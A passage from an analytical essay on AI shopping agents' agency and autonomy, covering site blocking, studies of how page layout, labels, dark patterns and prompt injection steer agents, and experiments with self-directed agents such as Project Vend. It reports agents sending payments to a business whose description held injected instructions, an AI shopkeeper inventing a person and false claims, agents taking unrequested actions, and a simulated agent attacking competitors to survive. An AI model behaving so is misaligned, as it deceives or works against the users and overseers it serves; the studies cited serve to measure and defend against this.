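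The rules could establish the full price, including shipping and tax, at only 18 merchants. For the simple program, the rules classified the full price as undetermined at 178 merchants, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41, and gave no result for the other 134.

These figures probably overstate how poorly shops work for agents. The test stopped before the cart and the checkout, where American shops commonly add tax. The agent in the coffee filters example also learned its total at the checkout, and a person would have had to go that far too. In addition, an AI model that audited 192 of the rules' verdicts on prices and other terms agreed with only 62%, and found that most of the errors counted against the merchant.

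The missing totals still matter to an agent comparing ten shops, because it may have to start ten checkouts. An agent that isn't allowed into a checkout can't finish the comparison. But a missing total doesn't always prevent a decision. At the resort, the agent couldn't work out the tax, yet it could reject the offer because the cancellation rule clearly didn't meet the customer's requirements.

### Amazon and Muse

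In September 2026, Amazon deliberately blocked Meta's Muse agent over concerns about security, privacy and transparency, after first asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to be storing customers' login details, according to McSaveney. Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*).

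Robots.txt did not help Amazon block Meta's Muse, because the file addresses automated visitors by name and Muse did not identify itself. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Staying anonymous may let an agent into more sites, but it also gives shops a reason to distrust it.

Amazon has a commercial motive too. Goswami expects retailers like Amazon to resist agents because they want to keep human shoppers' attention, which lets them sell advertising and suggest extra purchases. An agent looking for the cheapest filters has little use for ads or suggestions. Amazon doesn't object to automated shopping in general, since InternetUA reports that its own Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other brands' websites. Its security concerns may still be sincere, but its commercial motive suggests that better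 security alone might not restore Muse's access.

Other companies have different reasons, and some don't mean to block agents at all. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes security measures, mistaken detection of agents as scrapers (programs that copy a site's content) and deliberate blocks. InternetUA gives examples. JPMorgan Chase tries to stop agents that move money by logging in with a customer's details and reading the screen. EBay's rules forbid unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf. Walmart, one of Meta's partners, said it hadn't designed its check for human visitors to block AI assistants, but the check stopped Muse. Walmart can fix that by changing a setting, but neither a better model nor a better interface would have changed Amazon's decision.

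### Agency and reach

Of the three limits, only the reliance on pages made for people is fading. Agents have become much better at using these pages, as rising scores on Online-Mind2Web suggest, and on some sites they can now use tools instead. Agents will always need some interface, as people do. They also still need permission, and this may matter more as they become capable enough to worry shops and banks.

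A website's refusal limits what an agent can reach without changing the agent itself. After Amazon's block, Muse could presumably still compare products, notice a late delivery date and place an order at other shops. People are in the same position when a shop bans them. A shop refuses to sell knives to children because children are able to buy them. Likewise, JPMorgan wouldn't need to block agents that couldn't move money. A refusal is therefore a poor argument against agency, though it doesn't prove agency either, since sites also block simple scrapers.

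Some accounts do connect agency with how much a system can do. Franklin and Graesser's reasoning about a robot that can't sense anything in the dark implies that a web agent would stop being an agent if every website blocked it, but not if only one shop did. Dung says agency varies partly with efficacy, and MacDermott and colleagues say it varies partly with the range of available options. By either standard, a shopping agent that loses access to Amazon has somewhat less agency. The same is true of a human shopper, so these accounts don't support the claim that only the software's agency is borrowed.

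Permission matters more directly to autonomy, because a site owner can limit the autonomy that a user has granted. A user can let her agent buy filters from any store without asking her, but Shopify's rules still require it to ask, and Amazon can refuse to deal with it.

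## How far web pages and their text steer the agent's choices

A shop that allows agents can still influence what they buy. Suppose a user asks for "some coffee filters" and the agent always picks whatever the shop lists first. The order goes through, so the agent passes any test of task completion, but the shop in effect chose the filters when it sorted its list. If a brand had paid for the top place, the agent spent the user's money as the brand intended.

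Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy don't capture how easily web pages can steer an agent, but this matters if autonomy means more than working unsupervised. An agent that a page can easily redirect isn't choosing its own goals, and it may not be pursuing its user's goals either.

### Position, price and labels

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES to measure such influences one at a time. Each page showed eight real Amazon products of one kind, such as staplers, in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, they made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the positions were random, differences between the products can't explain why agents favoured the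 top row.

The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j has a score Uⱼ and the probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

The parts of the score for row and price are

Uⱼ = a × topⱼ − b × ln(priceⱼ) + other terms

where topⱼ is 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. For Claude Sonnet 4, a was 1.224 and b was 1.623. Moving up a row therefore makes up for multiplying the price by exp(a/b), or about 2.1. On these figures, a pack of filters at $9.10 in the top row would appeal to the agent about as much as the same pack at $4.29 below it.

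The first three rows of the table show how often an agent would choose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |

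The agents seem to discount advertising, but sponsors usually buy a better position along with the "sponsored" label. For all three models, being in the top row helped a listing more than the label hurt it.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when they received a plain list of product data instead of a page, so giving agents their own interface won't remove the problem. The three models preferred different columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Sellers can also influence agents through wording. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised the product's share by more than 20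 points.

How often an added sentence gets a product chosen is a poor measure of how strongly it influences a model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, one with an added sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six kinds of added wording got its product chosen at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026. Still, a model that stops choosing the recommended headphones once they cost a fifth more is weighing the recommendation against the price rather than simply obeying it.

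Newer models are open to influence too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents through a simulated grocery store, using six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents were more likely to choose a product when the shop had preselected it. Reasoning at length before choosing weakened this effect, mainly in each provider's larger model. But it also made agents, mainly those built on the smaller models, more responsive to messages about what other people did. An agent that reasons longer about a page may find more on it that looks like a reason to choose a product.

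### The first offer

When sellers have agents too, speed can matter more than quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which up to 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with some of them, received offers and paid for one. Its instructions were to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

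Every model accepted the first offer it received at least 60% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did. They hardly ever accepted the third. The order of the search results barely affected GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although position on the page had affected both in ACES. A bias measured in one shop may therefore not appear in another.

Taking the first offer can hurt the customer when offers differ in quality. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its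 food.

### Text that passes for an instruction

Position and labels affect how an agent pursues its user's goal, but prompt injection can replace the goal. Prompt injection is text in a page or message that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. Models are vulnerable to it because, in the loop described earlier, the user's request and the page arrive in a single sequence of tokens, and the model has to work out from that text who wrote each part. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow instructions only from some of them, which makes it less likely to obey a page but doesn't rule it out.

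Injection exploits the same flexibility that lets a user switch an agent from buying filters to buying tea with one sentence. When an injection succeeds, the agent is much closer to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette than it is during an ordinary purchase, because somebody wanted that particular action and wrote the text to produce it.

Some models resist manipulative text far better than others. Bansal and colleagues had businesses put false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors or injected instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the stronger injections sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description contained injected instructions.

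Developers' own tests also show progress, although the best recent figures cover various kinds of misbehaviour rather than injection alone. OpenAI designed a test using computer tasks it selected because they tend to provoke such misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of them, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Adding a program that reviews the agent's actions cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, so an agent's resistance depends partly on its harness. Even a very low rate of successful injection could matter, because many agents can read the same page. If an injection worked on one agent in a thousand and 100,000 agents read the page, it would redirect about 100 of them.

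### Designs that mislead people and agents

Many websites already use dark patterns, which are designs that lead people to do things they didn't intend, such as buying insurance because the box was already ticked. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents and 200 people on 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the designs worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, and on people 31% of the time. Without these designs, none of the agents made the unwanted choices, and they completed nearly every task.

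Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no such gap. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and gave shopping tasks to five agents and 29 people, most of whom assumed that the designs belonged to the sites. The studies sort designs differently, but some categories are close enough to compare. The figures show how often the design worked:

| | People, *DECEPTICON* | Agents, *DECEPTICON* | People, *SusBench* | Agents, *SusBench* |
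|---|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | 31% | 60–79% | 33% | 32–38% |
| Unrequested extras or preselected options | 55% | 50–86% | 56% | 63–87% |
| Claims of popularity | 18% | 60–94% | 9% | 6–7% |

The two studies largely agree that preselected options sway both people and agents, but they disagree completely about claims of popularity. A likely reason is how much the requests left open. Differences between models can't be the main reason, because both studies tested agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Guo and colleagues made their instructions specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask anything. By contrast, one *DECEPTICON* task asked for "the best Air Fryer", and a pop-up urged visitors to buy a certain one before it was gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing when it did little reasoning, but when it did much more, it decided that the pop-up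 might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought that product. An agent asked to find a specific air fryer wouldn't have needed such a clue.

Cuvin and colleagues also report that more capable models are more susceptible to dark patterns, which worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest of four related Qwen models and 73.7% of the time on the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest, so it may often have failed before reaching the dark pattern. Adding a second model that looked for dark patterns and warned the agent reduced the patterns' success rate by about 29% on average.

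Human oversight only partly protects agents from manipulative web designs. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people fall for these designs out of habit, while agents fall for them because they focus on finishing the task. People overseeing an agent avoided more of the designs, but they focused on the path the agent was taking and noticed fewer tricks themselves.

### Whether people are any different

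Shops steered people's choices long before agents existed. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, recall that when the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger and more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose, though its price and quality had not changed. An agent that scored each product separately would not be affected by the new model. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which people bought more when fees were revealed late, and point out that an agent with a fixed budget can simply stop. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments with 2,012 people in which a persuasive conversation led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did.

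*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how product information steers agents and people. The researchers gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products, sometimes adding a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" People were 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating, 9 points if it was cheaper and 10 points if it had the added sentence. Only the effect of the added sentence was statistically significant. A higher rating alone made most models 30 to 80 points more likely to choose a product, and the researchers conclude that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people.

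Under that conclusion, an agent is susceptible if it responds to price and ratings, though most users would want it to consider both. The added sentences are a better test of steering, and the results are mixed. They affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people, but shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37 points. When the two products had identical prices and ratings, the sentences shifted some models' choices by more than 50 points, but the researchers didn't test people on that version. Perhaps people would also rely heavily on "best seller" if nothing else distinguished the products.

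Averages over people can also mislead. If one shopper always takes the first product and another always takes the last, their average shows no preference for either position, even though position fully determines what each of them buys. Running one model a thousand times is more like watching one shopper a thousand times than watching a thousand shoppers once. A fair comparison would give many people many choices each, with the same pages and requests as the agents and some of their own money at stake. It would then express each influence as a price, as Buecheler and colleagues do. If the same things swayed people and agents in the same direction, and only the price differed, they would differ in degree.

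Some of this steering may go beyond the ways that pages influence human shoppers. Studies cited in *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) found that language models favour the first answer when they judge a pair, whereas human shoppers look more often at the centre of a display and at the middle shelves. Agents that share a model also share its habits, so an update like Gemini's can change all their preferences at once, which doesn't happen to a crowd of human shoppers. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because people can also be tricked into following planted instructions. A forged email from the boss can get an employee to buy gift cards, though an ordinary product description can't.

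A page also has less influence over an agent when the user says more about what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the effect of the added sentences nearly disappeared. The newer models in ACES almost never chose wrongly when the request named a brand, a colour or a budget. A shop can do much less to influence a request for the cheapest size 4 filters that can arrive by Friday than one that just says "get me some filters".

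## Whether starting tasks oneself is needed for autonomy

A precise request leaves a shop little room to steer an agent, but the agent still needs the request to start. In the coffee filters example, it did nothing until the user typed a message, and it stopped once the shop had confirmed the order. In an online argument about whether language models have agency, one participant complained that the models "react to stimuli, then go silent again" and care about nothing. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions drive current systems, which "remain predominantly reactive" and lack the intrinsic drives that open-ended exploration requires.

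The objection claims both that the model acts only when something else starts it and that it has no purposes of its own. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A nurse on a night shift may sit until a patient rings and return to her chair afterwards, but we don't conclude that she is indifferent to her patients.

### Five parts of initiative

Initiative has at least five parts, and a system can have some without the others. The table compares the agent that ordered the filters with a person who manages a shop for its owner.

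| | The web agent | The shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a run of work | The user's message | Opening time, a customer, a late delivery, or an idea she has on the way home |
| Where the overall goal comes from | The user | Mostly the owner, who wants a profit |
| Who chooses the subgoals | Mostly the agent | Mostly the manager |
| Whether the work continues after setbacks | Yes, until the harness reaches its limit on rounds | Usually, for months |
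| Whether the agent or manager can decline | It can refuse, or report that no pack fits | She can refuse an instruction or resign |

Outside requests, schedules or events prompt most of what the manager does in a day, so only a small part of it is self-initiated in the strict sense. If autonomy required every action to be self-initiated in this sense, hardly anyone with a job would be autonomous at work.

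### Replacing the person who presses start

Developers can easily remove the need for a person to start each task, most simply by using a schedule. For example, ordinary software could start the agent on the first of every month with an instruction to order filters.

An event can also start a run. Google's price tracking lets a shopper name an item, its size and colour, and the amount she wants to spend. When the price falls far enough, Google notifies her and, if the seller is eligible, offers to buy the item for her. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* says that the company buys only after she has confirmed the purchase and the shipping details. The price drop therefore triggers only a message, and the shopper still triggers the purchase herself by tapping a button labelled "Buy for me with GPay". If the price then rises above the total she confirmed, the purchase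 fails, according to Google's help page.

OpenClaw, the harness in the ClawBench tests, can run its model periodically. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. Each time, the harness sends a fixed message, formatted as a user message, with instructions to follow a checklist file if there is one and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. The message ends: "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK." The harness normally discards that reply, so the user sees nothing. The harness skips the run if the checklist file is empty, but if there is no file, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

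A user could add a line to the checklist telling the agent to order filters four weeks after the last order. The agent would then start shopping on a day when nobody had asked it for anything.

Developers deliberately cause some of the silence that critics complain about. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a "don't-invent-work guard" in another agent's harness, which tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The harness's developers evidently thought a model might otherwise invent work. A quiet agent may therefore be following instructions, so its quietness is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

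### A timer doesn't supply a motive

Critics reply that a person still starts the task when a timer prompts the model, because someone chose the interval and wrote the message. The model responds to that message as it would if the user had typed it. Immanuel Kant made a similar point in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) about a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once someone has wound it up. He thought that freedom would be a poor thing if it were no more than what a turnspit has.

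The critics are right that adding a timer doesn't give an agent a motive, but an agent that needs a trigger may still have one. A baker's alarm clock wakes her at four, but it doesn't change her reasons for baking. To find out whether an agent has a purpose, we have to look at what it does once it has started.

An agent can also arrange its own triggers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper with a tool for setting reminders for itself. When a reminder goes off, the agent restarts because of its own earlier decision. A critic can point out that a person started the first run, but that doesn't explain why the agent later runs at, say, three o'clock to check on a delivery.

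### Agents without a task

If a model only reacts, it should have little to do when nobody gives it a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested this by running six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the harness immediately ran the model again with its earlier messages and a note it had written to itself. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply, but they could not act on anything else.

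Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
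| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 studied how ants find food and designed a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by reading the code, since it couldn't run the program. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, then designed a better experiment.

These agents clearly chose their own subgoals, but whether they chose their overall goals depends on how one reads the prompt. It included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", which sounds like an employer giving someone the afternoon off. If she spends it gardening, she has chosen to garden, even though her employer's remark prompted her. But the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose what to explore. That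 is closer to an employer asking her to spend the afternoon exploring, which is a task, though a very broad one.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 received the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why GPT-5 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy. If the model made no difference and runs fell into the three patterns at their overall rates, there would be only about a 3% chance that at least three of the six models would stick to one pattern. So the models seem to have had different inclinations already, which Szeider thinks probably reflect training rather than self-awareness. The operator also had some influence. When an Opus agent asked how one could win at their interaction, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent then reflected on how finitude creates meaning.

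In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received a text description of it, could walk, jump, carry and throw, and kept notes between hourly resets. Software sent "Begin" and then prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped. A starting file described the agent as curious and easily bored, but nobody told it to do anything in particular.

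The agents built towers, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another accidentally threw the ring into the ocean and built a heart to commemorate it. When prompted to continue, agents sometimes replied with a single dot and did nothing, which was about as close to declining as the set-up allowed.

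Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned from their hobbies or only written stories about them. They gave the experienced agents four new tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. In the task of getting objects onto the island's highest point, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 and newcomers 3.5, though the two groups built about equally tall towers. Six agents had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. When the researchers erased this trick from one agent's notes, the time it needed to land a block on the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The agents' self-chosen activities had therefore changed what they could do later.

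The experiment shows that a prompt with almost no content can lead to 30 hours of varied activity. The word "continue" doesn't explain why that activity included bowling. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent would start anything without a prompt, since each agent needed a message to keep going.

However, models don't choose goals the way people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, players picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients. Nobody told them which potions to learn, and the people didn't know that a test would follow.

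People chose the easier potions 61% of the time and gradually learned a range of recipes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B preferred the easy ones more strongly. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people while they could choose their own goals, but their scores dropped sharply when the test covered every potion. They had apparently found something that worked and kept doing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were more like people's, and it remembered nearly all the recipes. Runs of the same model also varied much less than people did.

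These results count against using a model as a stand-in for a person who is deciding what to pursue. They are weaker evidence against autonomy, because someone who always picks the easy option is still choosing. The game also measures how models choose from a list of six goals written by the researchers, while the agents on the island had no such list.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) cites an earlier simulation in which agents facing scarcity sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, even attacking competitors. A survival drive might seem a better candidate for a goal of the model's own, because it competes with the user's goal. But a model could have learned this behaviour from stories about people in the same position.

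### An AI shopkeeper

Project Vend tested initiative in a real business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The trial lasted about a month, according to the journalist Noor Al-Sibai. The agent, called Claudius, was given its overall goal in an instruction that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*: "Your task is to generate profits". Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves.

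According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful substances, but the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to many customers who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days.

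Claudius also did things that nobody had asked for. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, claimed that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff when people questioned this. These actions were hardly a sign of self-government, since a person who does something unprompted while confused isn't more autonomous for it.

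In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had a web browser, better records and a reminder tool, but had to check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer.

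Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius focused on profit. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The agents kept each other running without a person, but they drifted away from the goal. Persisting at a task therefore requires staying on its goal as well as continuing to run.

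*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending experiment had led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave it to an agent called Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. Another agent received a lease and a budget for a café in Stockholm, where business was good in the first weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The San Francisco shop has done worse, and a reporter who visited found it empty of customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

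In August 2026 news came out that Luna had recommended dismissing an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that people had reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had warned the employee repeatedly. It had written the shop's policy itself but forgot it and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, takes the case to show how hard agents find it to act without direct prompts. Since Luna had already written the rule, it seems to have failed to act more because it forgot the rule than because it lacked a motive.

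### Subgoals that nobody requested

An agent can show a lot of initiative in how it pursues an assigned goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents pursuing an assigned goal in an evaluation took large actions that nobody had requested. So a person can assign a goal without choosing the steps the agent takes towards it, and might not have approved them.

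Some unrequested subgoals don't serve the main goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid world that had to fetch a key to get through a door. The agent did this reliably, but when the researchers removed the door, the now useless key still affected its behaviour. A shopping agent might similarly collect a discount code that doesn't apply to the item it was asked to buy. Someone who saw only this detour could wrongly conclude that the agent had a purpose of its own.

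### Guiding an action without starting it

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening. He rejected accounts, such as Davidson's, on which what caused the movement makes it an action. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to step in.

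On this account, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it, not on what set it off. A sneeze isn't an action, even though it begins inside the person, because she doesn't guide it. A courier guides her trip all the way, so it is an action even if a client's call prompted it. A web agent that detects an empty cart and tries another button is at least correcting its course as guidance requires.

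Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. For example, a person's pupils adjust to the light without her guiding them. A sceptic can say that everything a web agent does is like this. That is open to reasonable dispute, but the answer doesn't depend on who started the task.

Even the enactive account, which requires an agent to be the active source of what it does, doesn't require it to begin without a stimulus. One of its standard examples of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is an external stimulus. So neither account requires self-initiation in the strict sense for agency. According to Dung, a system has more agency if it starts its own behaviour, but it can be an agent without doing so.

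### Endorsing a goal and making a law

Autonomy might still require starting tasks oneself. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt described a "wanton", a being that acts on its desires but doesn't care which of them move it to act. This term captures the critics' worry better than "reactive" does, because a wanton could keep starting new projects without governing itself. A courier who endorses her reasons for working governs herself even when someone else started the job.

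Luna may appear to endorse its job. In *On Running a Real Business*, a text in the voice of the shop's agent, the agent says it would rather run a real business than mine Bitcoin because it learns from unreliable suppliers and broken tools. An agent that endorsed its assigned goal would say something like this, but models can produce such statements very easily. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that researchers had trained into misbehaviour named goals such as "World Domination" when asked what they would pursue if nobody controlled them. Further training changed how these models described themselves.

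Behaviour over time would be better evidence of autonomy. While running a shop, Claudius announced that it would stop giving discounts and then started giving them again, like Frankfurt's addict, who takes a drug he would prefer to resist. A simpler explanation is that it forgot. An agent that remembered its decision and kept to it while customers pleaded for discounts would seem much more self-governing, even if someone else had given it the shop.

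In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant judges autonomy by the principle behind an action. He holds that a will is autonomous when it gives itself a law that everyone could act on, and not when it takes its principle from something it happens to want. So someone who gets up unprompted because she craves coffee has started the action herself but has not acted autonomously in Kant's sense. A clerk who keeps a promise because it is right to keep promises can be acting autonomously even if the customer had to remind her.

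Cloos and colleagues describe an agent on the island that did something resembling making a law for oneself. It celebrated a juggling record of 50 throws and catches, then checked the timing and realised that the cube had never really flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule, which nobody else had set or would have enforced. For Kant, it would matter whether the agent kept to the rule because reason demanded it, and a transcript can't show that. But a system that needs a prompt to continue can evidently hold itself to standards in this everyday sense.

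The objection gets more support from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which considers freedom as the power to begin a series of events by oneself, without earlier natural causes determining it. Kant's example is getting up from a chair. If autonomy requires this power, a model that runs on an ordinary computer presumably lacks it. But the model would still lack it if no user or timer started its tasks. An experiment also couldn't show that a person has this power, so it can't justify distinguishing people from models by how often they need prompting.

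### Goals that come from outside

People's goals have outside causes too. Someone wants coffee because of her body chemistry, her parents' habits and perhaps an advertisement. If outside causes ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Frankfurt's account allows for such causes, since he thought it conceivable that prior causes determine even whether a person has free will.

Critics can answer that engineers gave the model its inclinations on purpose, which is close to Hakli and Mäkelä's point about robots. A stronger objection is that developers and users keep control of the model afterwards. A user can change its goal from filters to tea with one sentence, and a developer can retrain it, whereas parents have no such control over a grown child whose goals they shaped. This difference matters for autonomy, but it doesn't depend on who starts a task, since a developer could still retrain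 an agent that started itself every morning and chose its own projects.

### What would be missing

In the engineers' sense, an agent's autonomy depends on how much it relies on its user, and needing the user to start a run is a small part of that. An agent that needs one typed request a month and then shops without help is more autonomous than one that starts itself every half hour but asks permission for each click.

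Autonomy in the sense of choosing one's own goals requires one part of initiative by definition, because the overall goal can't come entirely from someone else. The trigger can still come from outside, as in the example of the free afternoon. The agent that bought the filters lacks this autonomy because the user chose the goal, and it would still lack it if a timer had delivered her request.

If autonomy means governing oneself by reasons one endorses, it doesn't matter where the goal came from. The ability to decline seems more important, since it is hard to call a goal one's own if one could not have turned it down. Frankfurt would disagree, because his willing addict can't refuse the drug but still acts on a desire he wants to be moved by.

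Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, come close to the critics' description of language models. *Auto-activation deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who may do nothing for hours when left alone but can carry out complicated tasks when someone prompts them. If such a patient gets dressed because her daughter suggests it, she still dresses herself, and she may have her own reasons for agreeing. But she has lost much of her control over how she spends her day, because other people have to get her started. So the ability to start tasks matters for running one's own life, even though an action can be autonomous without it. Similarly, a web agent that never starts by itself can choose the filters and buy them, but somebody else decides whether it shops at all.

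## Whose act an order is in law

When a web agent orders the wrong coffee filters, somebody has to pay for them or for sending them back, even if a court rules that nobody made a contract. A judge has to decide who bought the filters, although philosophers can leave that question open. Courts and legislators have therefore had to say whether an order is the act of the user, the company that provides the agent, or the agent itself. We can compare their answers with the three views.

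### How Comet shops on Amazon

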